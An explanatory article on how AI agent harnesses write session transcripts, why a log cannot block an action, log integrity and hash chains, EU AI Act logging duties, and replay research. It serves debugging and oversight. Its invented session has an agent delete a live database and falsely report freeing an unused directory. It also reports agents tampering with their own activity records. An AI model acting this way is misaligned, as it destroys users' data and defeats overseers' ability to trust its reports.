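# Transcript files of AI agent sessions: what they offer for replay and debugging, and why they cannot block an action

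## How an agent session runs and when its transcript is written

A transcript file is the record an AI agent's software keeps of a session: what a person asked for, what the language model replied, which actions the model requested and what came back from them. Developers use transcripts to step through an old session, find out why an agent failed, or establish what it did to a machine. People sometimes also count the transcript as a safety measure. Whether it is one depends largely on when the software writes each line.

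An agent is a language model that runs in a loop inside other software. The model itself only turns text into text. The software around it, called the harness, sends it prompts, carries out the actions it requests and writes the transcript. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compares the source code of eleven harnesses and defines the harness as everything in the agent except the model. The eleven include those of two coding agents, Claude Code from Anthropic and Codex CLI from OpenAI. A session is one continuous run of an agent, including any later resumption of the same conversation.

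### One pass through the loop

When a person types a request, the harness sends it to the model with standing instructions, a list of available tools and the conversation so far. The model keeps nothing between calls, so the harness resends the history each time. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes this for Qwen Code, an open-source coding agent, where every new call to the model includes all the earlier replies, tool calls and outputs. GitHub's *The agent loop* describes the same process for the company's Copilot CLI, where each iteration of the loop is exactly one call to the model.

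The model then replies with text, a tool call, or both. A tool call is a structured request for an action. It names one of the available tools, such as a shell (the program that runs typed commands), and supplies the arguments, such as the command to run. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The model emits a request, and other code performs the operation. A reply containing a deletion command therefore deletes nothing unless a program executes the command.

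That program is usually the harness, and harnesses differ in what they do between receiving a request and executing it. Mini-SWE-Agent, a research harness of about 100 lines of Python, does very little. In the condensed listing that Barbaste and colleagues print, it checks its limits on cost and number of steps, queries the model, and then executes any actions in the reply. Pi, another of the eleven, refuses to execute any tool call from a reply that ran into the length limit, because the arguments may be incomplete and still look valid. OpenCode asks the user for permission when the model makes the same call three times in a row. Claude Code applies rules that allow some tools, forbid others and refer the rest to a person. If it refuses a call, the session continues. According to Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, the model receives a rejection message in place of the tool's output,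 and typically tries something else or reports that it could not proceed.

If the harness allows the call, the tool runs. Some tools only read files or search directories. Others have side effects, which are changes outside the conversation, such as a deleted file, a sent message or an altered database record. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, points out that a coding agent's main output is often the code it writes or edits on the user's machine, and that the closing message only announces the work. Side effects also make the order of events matter. If a harness sends the model a wrong message, it can send a correction in the next call, but correcting the conversation does not restore a deleted directory.

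The harness collects the tool's output, appends it to the conversation and calls the model again. This repeats until a reply contains no tool call, at which point the harness shows the reply to the user and stops. Anthropic works through a request to fix some failing tests. The model first calls the shell to run the tests, and three fail. It then reads two files, edits one and runs the tests again, and closes with a sentence to the user, which makes four replies in all. (Anthropic calls each of these round trips a turn. Bolin uses "turn" for the whole stretch from the user's message to the model's closing one, however many tool calls lie between. "Pass" is a safer word for the single trip: one call to the model plus the execution of whatever it requested.)

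Certain tools, including web search, can depart from this order because Anthropic can run them on its own servers while the model is still producing its response. Anthropic notes that such a tool has usually finished by the time the developer's application sees any trace of the call. The model still requests the operation before it runs, but only the company that runs the server can intervene between the two.

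### Hooks

Many harnesses offer hooks so that people other than the harness's developers can run code between the request for an action and the action itself. A hook is a program that the harness starts when a session reaches a fixed point in the loop. The user or an administrator supplies the program and chooses the point, and the harness passes the program a description of what is happening.

Anthropic's *Hooks reference* lists more than thirty such points for Claude Code, three of which matter most for following a session. `UserPromptSubmit` comes after a person submits a prompt and before the model processes it. `PreToolUse` comes after the model requests a tool call and before the tool executes. `PostToolUse` comes after the tool succeeds. A hook at `PreToolUse` receives the tool's name, the full arguments and an identifier for the call, and it can block the call. A hook at `PostToolUse`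 cannot, because the tool has already run. Anthropic also distinguishes between events that represent an action a hook can still block and events that represent something that has already happened or that nothing can prevent.

Some other agents also have hooks. Barbaste and colleagues count eleven hook events in Google's Gemini CLI, including one that fires before each tool call is selected, and they found that Codex had adopted Claude Code's hook event names word for word. Mini-SWE-Agent, by contrast, goes straight from the model's reply to execution.

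### The file

Claude Code keeps one transcript file per session in a folder on the user's own machine. The file is in JSONL format, so each line is a complete object in JSON, a text notation for data made of named fields. A harness can add a line at the end without changing the earlier ones, and a script can read the file one line at a time. According to Anthropic's *Manage sessions*, a line may hold a message, a tool call or its result, a record of a request that the harness sent to the model, or metadata. Willison (2025), a software developer, found 379 megabytes of these files on his machine. Other harnesses store sessions differently. OpenHands, for example, builds the conversation on a persistent log of events. Even within Claude Code, the layout of an entry is internal and changes between versions.

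A reader of such a file can use identifiers to match each result to its request. The order of entries is not enough, because one reply can contain several tool calls and many harnesses run some of them at the same time. In an example that Bolin gives from Codex, the model requests the command `cat README.md`, which prints a file, and the request and the entry with the command's output carry the same `call_id`.

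The order of entries in a transcript may also not match the order of the conversation. Anthropic warns that if a user resumes one session in two terminal windows, Claude Code interleaves the messages from both in one transcript. A harness can keep such threads apart by giving each entry its own identifier and storing with it the identifier of the previous entry in its thread. A reader can then start from the last entry and follow the identifiers back through the conversation, skipping any lines that belong to another thread.

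The transcript file lags behind the session. The harness keeps the working copy of the conversation in memory and builds the next prompt from it. Claude Code saves to disk continuously but asynchronously, so the loop carries on without waiting for the write to finish. Anthropic warns hook developers that the transcript "may lag the in-memory conversation", so a hook that opens the file may not find the most recent messages. The loop does not need the file for its next step, and a user can turn off transcript writing in every mode by setting an environment variable.

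When someone resumes a session, Claude Code loads the saved messages, calls and results from the file, with a summary in place of any older ones it has condensed. It does not rerun a tool that was still running when the previous process died. Barbaste and colleagues describe how another harness, OpenCode, saves certain pending jobs, such as launching a subordinate agent, as parts of the message log, and its loop picks them up from there one at a time. OpenCode therefore writes the entry before the job runs, but the entry is an instruction to start the job, and the loop carries it out as soon as it reaches it.

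### An invented session

The following session, including its field names and times, is invented. A coding agent runs on a server with permission to execute any shell command. Its user asks it to free some disk space. The directory `/srv/old-data`, despite its name, holds the files of a live database. Each row of the table represents one line of the transcript, except the row in bold, which has no corresponding line.

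| Entry | Previous entry | Call | Time | What the entry records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e1 | none | none | 14:06:58 | The user's prompt: the disk is nearly full, free up some space |
| e2 | e1 | c1 | 14:07:03 | The model requests `du -sh /srv/*`, which lists directories with their sizes |
| e3 | e2 | c1 | 14:07:09 | Result: `app` 2 GB, `logs` 5 GB, `old-data` 48 GB |
| e4 | e3 | c2 | 14:07:13 | The model requests `ls /srv/old-data`, which lists the directory's contents |
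| e5 | e4 | c2 | 14:07:13 | Result: `PG_VERSION`, `base`, `global`, `pg_wal` and a few other names |
| e6 | e5 | c3 | 14:07:19 | The model writes that `old-data` looks like a leftover copy and requests `rm -rf /srv/old-data`, which deletes the directory and everything in it |
| **no entry** | | **c3** | **14:07:19** | **Last moment to stop the deletion: the harness has the request and has not yet started the command** |
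| e7 | e6 | c3 | 14:07:23 | Result: no output, exit code 0, which signals success |
| e8 | e7 | none | 14:07:27 | The model's closing message: it removed an unused directory and freed 48 GB |

In the file itself, e6 and e7 would look something like this:

```json
{"id":"e6","previous":"e5","type":"tool_call","call_id":"c3","text":"old-data looks like a leftover copy.","tool":"shell","input":{"command":"rm -rf /srv/old-data"}}
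{"id":"e7","previous":"e6","type":"tool_result","call_id":"c3","exit_code":0,"output":""}
```

The user could have prevented the loss earlier by wording the prompt more narrowly, or an administrator could have done so by denying permission to delete anything under `/srv`. The last chance to prevent it comes after the model has produced the request in e6 and before the harness starts `rm`. Killing the command a second later saves only part of the database, and that part may be useless.

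The harness determines how long that last moment lasts. If it runs the command immediately, the moment is the time a computer needs to go from one instruction to the next, which is too short for a person to intervene. If the harness first calls a hook or asks a human to approve the command, the moment lasts as long as the harness waits for the answer. Anthropic's example of a `PreToolUse` hook is a short script that denies any shell command containing `rm -rf`, and it would have blocked this command.

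Writing e6 to the file has no such effect. The line might reach the disk a few milliseconds before `rm` starts, while it runs, or after it finishes, and the directory would be gone by 14:07:23 in each case.

The eight lines are, however, very useful to anyone who investigates later, because they contain the exact command, the time of the loss and a likely cause. `PG_VERSION` and `pg_wal` in e5 are names that the database system PostgreSQL gives to its own files, so evidence that the directory held a database was in the model's input six seconds before it produced a request to delete the directory. The one message that the user was sure to read, e8, reports a success, so a user who had only that message would not know where to start looking.

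In this half-minute session, the transcript is close to ideal for debugging and useless for blocking an action. Real sessions are longer, real transcripts have gaps, and some uses are harder to classify than these two. For each use, the question is whether a transcript is enough or whether something has to act before the tool runs.

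## What a transcript contains, what it omits and how far it can be trusted

The transcript may not have been the only record of the deletion in the invented session. The server's operating system may have logged the start of `rm`, and PostgreSQL keeps its own log. An investigator has to know which program wrote each record and what information that program received.

### Transcripts and other logs

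*Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an interaction log from a runtime trace. An interaction log holds the prompts sent to the model and its replies. For an agent, it also holds a person's feedback and any decisions to approve or reject an action. A runtime trace holds each tool call with its arguments and result, and records which configured items, such as instruction files, the agent actually used. The guidelines recommend that researchers publish both, because a reader with only one cannot tell whether a success came from the model, the tools or the way the two worked together.

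A transcript usually mixes the two in one file. The harness writes all of it, so it omits what happens between the request for an action and the returned output. The operating system and any remote service keep their own records of that interval.

| Record | Who writes it | What it would hold of the invented session |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction log | The harness | The user's request and the model's written replies, including the claim that it removed an unused directory |
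| Runtime trace | The harness | Calls c1, c2 and c3 with their arguments and results |
| Transcript | The harness | Both of the above, in one file |
| Operating system's log | The operating system | The start of `rm` under the agent's account, and perhaps each file it removed, if an administrator had switched on such logging beforehand |
| Remote service's log | The company that runs the service | Nothing, since the agent used no remote tool. If it had sent an email, the mail provider would have a record of accepting the message |

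An operating system's log is valuable mainly because different software writes it. If it agrees with the transcript, the investigator has two sources for the same event. The user of a commercial agent that runs on the vendor's servers may have much less evidence. Baltes and colleagues point out that such a user often receives only the final response, without a list of the tool calls behind it.

### What Claude Code writes to disk

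Claude Code's transcripts are plaintext files that record whatever passes through a tool, including, according to Anthropic, file contents, command output and pasted text. They can also contain what the harness sends with the user's messages: the system prompt (the model's standing instructions), tool definitions, request parameters and the instruction files it loaded.

A transcript records what the agent reads and what its commands print, which helps with debugging but can expose secrets. If the agent opens a `.env` file, where developers often keep passwords and access keys, or runs a command that prints a credential, the value goes into the transcript. Claude Code does not encrypt transcripts, so the operating system's file permissions are their only protection. Anthropic suggests keeping transcripts for a shorter time, turning them off, or forbidding the agent to read credential files,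 which is the only one of the three that also keeps the secrets in those files from the model.

A transcript does not always contain all of a tool's output. Anthropic explains that when a shell command prints a very large amount, Claude Code saves the output to a separate file and replaces it in the transcript with the file's path and a preview. Someone who backs up only the transcript may miss most of the output.

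By default, Claude Code deletes transcripts once they are more than 30 days old. Users can change the period, with a minimum of one day. However, Claude Code normally keeps sessions that were started or last continued in the Claude Desktop app at any age, unless the user sets a separate limit. It also pauses the cleanup when it cannot safely determine the retention period, for example because a settings file is unreadable. A transcript containing credentials can therefore be kept longer than its owner intended. It is probably more common for a transcript to be deleted before someone needs it. For example, someone who notices in November that an agent deleted a backup in September may find that the transcript is gone too.

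A prompt that a hook blocks can still end up on disk. Suppose a company installs a `UserPromptSubmit` hook that rejects any prompt containing an access key, and an employee pastes one. The hook stops the prompt from reaching the model, and Claude Code shows the employee a message explaining the block. By default, that message ends with the original prompt, and Claude Code writes the message to the transcript, so the key is now stored in plaintext. A hook can make Claude Code omit the prompt from the message, but Anthropic warns that the text may still appear in the transcript and in a separate prompt history. Keeping a secret off the disk therefore takes other settings.

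### How Codex's files compare

OpenAI's *Codex CLI features* explains that Codex also keeps its transcripts on the user's machine so that people can resume earlier conversations. According to OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*, Codex saves them by default, and one setting turns this off. *Codex CLI Session Transcripts* (Vaughan, 2026) describes one JSONL file per session, sorted into folders by date, with a timestamped entry for each prompt, reply, tool call, approval decision and token count. Vaughan calls this transcript complete, which may well be true for the events he lists, but it contains little about what a command did once it was running.

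Claude Code deletes transcripts by age, while Codex lets the user cap the size of its history file and drops the oldest entries when the file exceeds the cap. With a cap set, a few busy days can push out records that would have lasted for months on a quieter machine.

The Codex format, like Claude Code's, can change. OpenAI's *Hooks* says it "is not a stable interface for hooks". A script that reads this month's files correctly may misread next month's, so Baltes and colleagues ask researchers who publish such files to describe the format and state the tool's version. Comparing different agents takes more work. In one case they cite, Bouzenia and Pradel converted 120 runs of three software engineering agents, with 2,822 model interactions in all, into a common format before releasing them.

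### Gaps in the record

The most useful account of what Claude Code's files lack is *Replay Claude Code Sessions Without Plugins or Configuration Changes*, an announcement from Apache SkyWalking, an open-source software-monitoring project. It introduces AI Sessionizer, an early-stage program that reconstructs past sessions from the files and plays them back in a browser. The announcement reports most of the gaps described below, but the examples are invented.

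Transcripts often omit the exact requests sent to the model. According to SkyWalking, the local files do not expose every request as the provider received it, nor every system instruction or retry. Anthropic lists the system prompt and request parameters among the things a transcript can hold, so some files will include some of this material, and a reader has to check each one. If the connection drops during a request and the harness sends it again, the transcript may contain one reply and no record of which attempt produced it.

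Hidden reasoning is harder to recover, because no other file on the machine is likely to contain it. Many models generate intermediate text before they reply, and the provider may withhold it. Codex has a setting that displays raw reasoning, but OpenAI notes that it has no visible effect with models that do not emit any. In the invented session, e6 includes the remark that `old-data` looks like a leftover copy. The file does not show why the model made that remark after receiving a listing that included `PG_VERSION`. The remark may also be an inaccurate account of the computation that produced the command.

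An agent can start a child agent to do part of its task. Claude Code may then store the main transcript in one place, the child's transcript in another, and descriptions of the child and the workflow in further files. If the agent in the invented session had delegated the cleanup, the main transcript would contain the assignment and the child's report. The `rm` command would be in the child's transcript, so a search of the main transcript for `rm` might find nothing.

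The file can also contain more than the model had in its input, because the harness summarizes older messages when a conversation grows too long. Suppose the user had opened a long session with an instruction never to touch `/srv/old-data`, and the summary left it out. An investigator reading from the top would find the instruction and might conclude that the model had disregarded it, even though it was no longer in the model's input when the model requested the deletion. To see what the model had in its input, the investigator must start from the most recent summary before the action.

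Timestamps can run backward from one record to the next. A child agent's record stamped 14:07:31 may come after its parent's record stamped 14:07:33. Sorting by time would change the order of the records and could put a result before its request. Sessionizer therefore uses the order in which the records arrived and matches results to requests by their identifiers.

A shell command can also do far more than it prints. Entry e7 records no output and exit code 0 for a command that destroyed 48 GB of data, and it would have recorded the same if the directory had been empty. If the command had been `./cleanup.sh`, the transcript would not show the script's contents unless the agent had opened it earlier. The investigator needs a backup or the operating system's log to find out which files the command deleted.

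### How Sessionizer grades its evidence

A timeline on a screen can look more certain than the records behind it. To prevent this, Sessionizer grades every claim it makes about a session as observed and replayable, observed but report-only, proposed, or unavailable. It separately labels how firmly it can connect one record to another. SkyWalking names five such labels, and the examples in this table illustrate what they could mean in practice.

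| Label for a connection | Illustration |
|---|---|
| Exact and unique | A result carries the identifier c3, and only one request does |
| Exact but ambiguous | A result carries the identifier c3, and two requests do |
| Strongly inferred | A child's file does not name its parent, but other evidence points clearly to one |
| Unresolved | A result carries an identifier that no request in the files has |
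| Conflicting | Two records name different parents for the same child |

When an identifier matches several candidates, Sessionizer leaves the match ambiguous rather than picking the most likely one. It also does not assign records to a session merely because they share a username or are close together in time. These rules are sensible for anyone reading transcripts by hand. It is unclear how well the program follows them, since the announcement describes pre-alpha software and reports no test of how often its connections are correct.

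The grades describe how well the records support a reconstruction. They don't cover whether anyone has changed the records since the harness wrote them.

### Integrity

Claude Code stores its transcript in the user's home folder, and the agent's commands normally run under that user's account. Unless something else restricts the agent, it can alter the record of its own actions. Chetan Arora of Monash University, who co-wrote the guidelines, told The Indian Express that roughly one in five of the agents involved in the 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had tried to tamper with their own activity records.

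A log that the agent can write to is weaker evidence than a copy the agent cannot reach. Even if nobody has altered the log, an investigator cannot confirm that from the log alone.

Codex can create an outside copy by sending events through a standard called OpenTelemetry to a collector, a server that gathers logs from other machines. The export is off by default. When a user turns it on, Codex still redacts the text of prompts unless configured not to, and for each tool result it sends the duration, whether the call succeeded and a snippet of the output. The outside copy is harder for the agent to alter than the local file but less informative, so an investigator would want both. Codex sends the events in batches during the session, so a crash could lose the newest ones.

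A hash chain is another way to detect changes. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, and with a good function nobody can feasibly find a second text that shares it. In a hash chain, the program that writes the log calculates each entry's fingerprint from the entry's text together with the fingerprint of the entry before. If $H$ is the hash function, $m_1, m_2, m_3$ are the entries and the sign $\Vert$ means "followed by", then

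$$h_1 = H(m_1), \qquad h_2 = H(h_1 \Vert m_2), \qquad h_3 = H(h_2 \Vert m_3).$$

Here are three entries from the invented session with made-up fingerprints, much shorter than real ones:

| Entry | Text | What goes into the hash function | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Result: the directory contains `PG_VERSION`, `base` and other names | Entry 1 | `4c1a` |
| 2 | Request: `rm -rf /srv/old-data` | `4c1a`, then entry 2 | `9e07` |
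| 3 | Result: exit code 0 | `9e07`, then entry 3 | `b3d2` |

Suppose entry 2 now reads `ls /srv/old-data`. An auditor recalculates its fingerprint and gets, say, `71f5`, which does not match the stored `9e07`. If the stored fingerprint has also been changed to `71f5`, the mismatch appears at entry 3 instead, because its fingerprint depended on `9e07`. Removing entry 2 would also cause a mismatch at entry 3. The "previous entry" identifiers in an ordinary transcript do not provide this protection, because they are only labels and stay the same when the text changes.

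Someone who controls the whole file can recalculate every fingerprint in the chain, so the auditor needs a copy of `b3d2` from somewhere that person cannot reach. The auditor also needs that copy to notice that the last entry is missing, because the first two entries form a valid chain on their own. A matching copy shows only that these three entries have not changed since someone stored it. The chain cannot prove that an entry was true when the harness wrote it, that the harness recorded every action or that its clock was right. A chain covering the full session would preserve the model's statement that it had removed an unused directory, but would not show whether the directory was in fact unused.

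### Logging and intervention in the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, has separate articles on keeping logs and on human intervention, both of which apply to systems it classes as high-risk. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes two groups of these systems, stand-alone ones in fields such as biometrics, employment, education and migration, and ones embedded in products that EU safety law already covers. An agent that ranks job applicants would belong to the stand-alone group, while a coding agent that frees up disk space would ordinarily belong to neither.

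None of these duties applies yet. Under the 2024 text, they were due to take effect on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems and a year later for those embedded in products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of the old deadlines.

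*Article 12*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires developers to build high-risk systems that "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over their lifetime. The logs must capture events relevant to spotting risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring of the system after sale and to the deployer's monitoring of it in use. The provider develops the system, or has it developed, and offers it under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses it. The article does not require a full transcript and has no rule on protecting logs against alteration.

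How much detail Article 12 requires is debatable. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are insufficient where people and AI systems work together, because many serious failures come from confusion over who was supposed to do or check what. In the invented session, for example, the transcript does not show whether anyone was responsible for reviewing deletions. The paper's argument is an interpretation of the law, not a ruling. Article 12 requires only traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose of the system", which leaves room for narrower interpretations.

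In the text adopted in 2024, Article 19 requires providers to keep the automatically generated logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. Article 26(6) places the same duty on deployers. Claude Code keeps transcripts for only 30 days by default, so an organisation that relied on them as the required logs would have to lengthen that period or store copies elsewhere.

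As adopted, Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to disregard or override the system's output and to halt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure. Even a detailed log cannot meet this requirement on its own. For most systems, however, Article 14 does not require a person to approve each action in advance.

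It does so in one case, remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, though EU or national law can exempt uses in policing, migration, border control and asylum. Article 12 requires the log to identify the people who verified the match.

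## What replaying a session can mean

People use "replay" for at least four operations on a recorded session. Playback displays the old session. Resuming or forking loads the saved conversation so that the model can continue from it. Full re-execution runs the agent's code again but answers every model and tool call from the record. Partial re-execution runs some steps live and answers the others from the record.

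A product's label doesn't reliably show which of these kinds of replay it performs. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes an open-source recorder for agent sessions with five replay modes, three of which run nothing. Its "exact" mode only reports whether the recorded session would qualify for an exact repetition.

### Playback

Playback needs only the files the harness has already written. Sessionizer, the viewer from Apache SkyWalking, can therefore show Claude Code sessions that ended before anyone installed it. It shows a child agent's work as a separate stream along a time axis. A reader can see what the agent had read before it requested a command, or which child agent ran the command.

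Sessionizer plays back a session without rerunning the model or executing any tool, so an old `rm` command only appears as text on the screen. For the same reason, playback can't show what would have happened under different conditions, such as whether another prompt would have kept the agent from deleting a database. To test that, a developer has to run the agent again with the new prompt.

### Resuming and forking

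To resume a session, the harness needs the saved conversation and some settings. According to Anthropic, the settings Claude Code restores include the model, any restrictions on the agent's tools and, in many cases, the permission mode, which determines which actions need a person's approval. If a session ran with permission checks bypassed and the user resumes it from the terminal, it starts in the mode a new session would have, unless the user enables the bypass again. Claude Code also does not restore directories that the user added during the session.

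Forking copies the conversation so that the user can try another approach and keep the original. In Claude Code, the `/branch` command copies the transcript and switches the running program to the copy. It doesn't copy the machine. Both branches work on the same disk, and a background command that started before the fork keeps running and reports to the new branch. (Claude Code has a separate checkpointing feature that can rewind code as well as the conversation.)

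Loading a conversation does not repeat its tool calls, but after the next prompt a live model can request new ones, and the harness can run them. Resuming a session is useful for continuing the work or asking about it. One of Anthropic's examples is resuming an old session with the prompt "summarize what we changed". The model writes a new reply from the saved conversation, so the reply is weaker evidence of what happened than the recorded calls.

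### Why the same prompts rarely give the same session

A developer could also type the original prompts into a fresh session. Seyedkazemi Ardebili calls this "a new experiment" when the model runs on a provider's servers, because the provider may have changed the model since. *PACE* (2026), which presents a system for restricting agents' tool use, reports its live reruns as non-deterministic replications, separately from replays of stored model outputs.

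Some of the variation is deliberate. A model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the server picks one. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. At temperature zero the server always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should give the same text every time.

It often doesn't, because the calculated probabilities themselves vary slightly. Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the sum. In ordinary 64-bit arithmetic,

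$$(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 = 0.6000000000000001, \qquad 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6.$$

A shared server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and its processors may add the same numbers in a different order when the batch size changes. Willison quotes a September 2025 analysis by Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, which names varying server load, and so varying batch size, as the main reason hosted models give different answers to the same request. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that fixing the random seed is not enough to prevent this, because the seed controls the random picks but not which other requests share the batch.

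A tiny numerical change usually makes no difference to the text. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that the effect was negligible for tokens with probabilities close to 0 or 1 but significant for those between about 0.2 and 0.8, where the model has real alternatives. But one changed token can redirect everything after it. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) sent 350 requests to a small Llama model one at a time, then sent them again under a load of six requests per second. The two outputs for each request typically agreed for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference, most pairs had almost no further stretch of text in common.

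In an agent session, the changed token may be part of a tool call. The tool then returns a different result, which changes the model's next input.

Servers also save work by reusing intermediate results for text they have already processed. Agents benefit greatly from this because the harness resends the whole conversation at every step. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) measured the effect on 80 tool-using sessions, with temperature at zero and requests sent one at a time so that batching could not affect the results. With reuse off, repeated runs matched in every token. For one small model, turning reuse on changed 37.4% of sessions when weights were stored at 16 bits each, and 82.5% when they were compressed to about four bits.

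These percentages come from one 7-billion-parameter model on one serving program and may not carry over to large commercial models. But the output depended on what the server had stored from earlier requests, so even a transcript with the exact text of every request would not contain enough to repeat the session.

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much whole agent runs vary. They ran three models in two harnesses on 500 programming tasks, ten times at each of two temperature settings, for 60,000 runs. With the model, harness and temperature fixed, the share of tasks solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst of the ten passes through the tasks. Results still varied at temperature zero, where one agent's score ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%. Runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of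 their tokens.

An overall score hides some of the variation between runs, because a task that newly fails can cancel out one that newly passes. *WatchPoint* (2026) compared individual tasks across two runs of the same coding model at temperature zero, and 113 of 980 (11.5%) switched between pass and fail.

In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) ran each of six agent-model pairings 52 times on the same machine-learning task. The typical standard deviation between runs of one pairing was larger than the gap between the best and worst pairings' averages. They fixed the agent versions and model names, but note that a provider can change the build, load or routing behind a hosted model at any time.

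Some agents are more consistent. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted 50 computer-use tasks five times each. It earned full credit in all five runs on 42 tasks and in none on six. A strong model's outcomes can therefore be stable on suitable tasks. But two runs can earn the same score through different actions, and an investigator often needs to know which actions the agent took.

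The world outside the model changes as well. If the user of the disk-cleanup agent repeated the prompt the next day, `du` would report different sizes, and the 48 GB directory would be missing from the list. If a request times out and is retried, the conversation may contain an error message that was not in the first session. An agent that routes work between several components may send it along a different path, so a step runs twice or not at all.

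### What deterministic inference has fixed

Engineers have made progress on the numerical part of the problem. vLLM and SGLang, two widely used open-source programs for running models on servers, now have modes intended to give the same numbers regardless of the batch. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested both. They processed the same text in different ways, such as alone and in a batch, or with and without stored results, and checked whether the model's raw scores for the next token matched bit for bit.

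On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, three of the four deterministic configurations matched in all 784 comparisons. On a smaller Gemma model, all four produced mismatches in every category of test. A mismatch in the scores may not change the chosen token, but developers who rely on exact repetition have to check their own model and settings.

Qin and colleagues also built their own engine, Vosti, and used machine-checked proofs to show that scheduling and stored results cannot change its scores. The scores matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. The guarantee holds for a fixed model and configuration on a single graphics processor. It doesn't cover a change of hardware, and Vosti does not yet support models spread over several processors.

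Determinism slows generation. When Gond and colleagues ran 11 simultaneous requests on SGLang, it produced 931 tokens per second in normal mode and about 415 in deterministic mode, even though only one request needed a repeatable answer. Their own system generates tokens the fast way, then recalculates them in groups of fixed size and rolls back to the last match if it finds a difference. More than half of the requests needed no rollback, and requests that don't need determinism can skip the check. Vosti is faster than vLLM's deterministic mode on long outputs but slower than SGLang's. It is also slower than the normal mode of either.

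The server's operator has to provide such a mode, so a developer who rents a model usually cannot solve the problem alone. It is easier with a local model. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), which uses replay to attribute a failure to a particular step, reports that a local model serving one request at a time with a fixed seed repeated itself exactly. Even then, the files, databases and websites the agent used may have changed.

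### Full re-execution

Full re-execution doesn't require the model to give the same reply twice. A recorder saves every model reply and tool result during the original session. During replay, the agent's ordinary code runs again, assembling prompts, reading replies and choosing what to do next. Whenever it calls the model or a tool, the replay software returns the saved result.

This lets a developer find a bug in the harness. Suppose the harness misread a tool's output and passed the wrong file name to the next step. The developer can rerun the same code on the same output as often as necessary, then fix the code and check that it reads the name correctly. Full re-execution can't show how the model would have responded to a better prompt, because no model runs.

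The replay software has to find the stored reply that matches each request. The system in *The Log is the Agent* (2026) computes a hash, or fingerprint, of the entire request: the system message, the user's messages, the model name, the tool definitions and the required output format. It stores the reply under that hash and returns it when the same request occurs again. An ordinary Claude Code transcript may not be enough for this, since the local files do not contain every exact request. A developer who wants full re-execution will generally have to install a recorder before the session.

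The code may also make a call that has no saved answer, for instance because someone has edited the code since the recording. By default, NovaFabric's "mocked" mode, its version of full re-execution, then ends the replay with an error. It does the same if a saved answer is left unused. It runs an unrecorded tool call that could change something only if the operator has passed a flag permitting that class of change. These defaults are sensible but cover only the calls that NovaFabric intercepts. It reports other network connections without blocking them, so code that contacts a service directly could still have a side effect during a replay.

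### Chronicle's cut-point replay

Partial re-execution tests a change to one part of an agent while the rest of the session stays as it was. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) presents a tool that does this. In one example, an agent is asked to sell about $1,000 worth of stock, but its order tool reads the amount as a number of shares and sells 1,000 of them, worth about $190,000. A developer adds a limit on order value and wants to know whether it would have stopped this sale.

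The developer must have marked the agent's boundaries before the incident. A boundary is a point where the code calls the model, calls a tool or decides which step comes next. Each time the agent passes a boundary, Chronicle saves a record of the input, the output and details such as the model's version, and never alters that record. It labels each record with the boundary's name and a count, so `agent[2]` is the second call to the model.

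To test the new limit, the developer chooses which of these steps run live:

| Step | What happens in the replay |
|---|---|
| `agent[1]` | Chronicle returns the model's recorded request to place the order |
| `place_order[1]` | The developer's current code runs with the recorded arguments |
| `agent[2]` | The model call runs live and receives whatever the order tool returned |

The developer then writes an assertion, a condition that the program checks automatically, such as "the tool refused the order". The test should fail on the old code and pass on the corrected code. A team can keep the recording and the assertion with its code and run the test after every change.

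Chronicle matches calls to saved answers by order, so the third call at a boundary gets the third saved answer for that boundary. If the recording contains one answer from a search tool and the edited code searches twice, Chronicle has no second answer to return and stops with an error. It also stops if the code makes fewer calls than the recording holds. These checks prevent a test from passing on a recording that no longer fits the code.

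Chronicle's check doesn't detect when the edited code makes the same calls in a different order, because every count is still correct. It also doesn't cover calls that the developer forgot to mark. An unmarked database query runs live in every replay and can return something new each time.

A simpler test would answer every call from the record, including calls to the order tool. Such a test is useless here because the tool's code never runs, so the recorded sale comes back and the test fails even after the developer has added a limit. Chawla and Koul tried both approaches on six failures, including a refund of the wrong size, an email to too many people and the deletion of a production file. In all six cases, the cut-point tests failed on the faulty code and passed on the corrected code, while the tests that answered every call from the record failed on both versions.

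They also made 192 small changes to the corrected tools, such as replacing one comparison with another, to see which ones the tests would catch. The cut-point tests caught 51, including every change that let the recorded unsafe action through. Most of the others did not change the tool's decision on the one recorded input. A recording tests a rule on only one case, so a limit that stops a sale of $190,000 may still have a mistake that matters only at $10,000.

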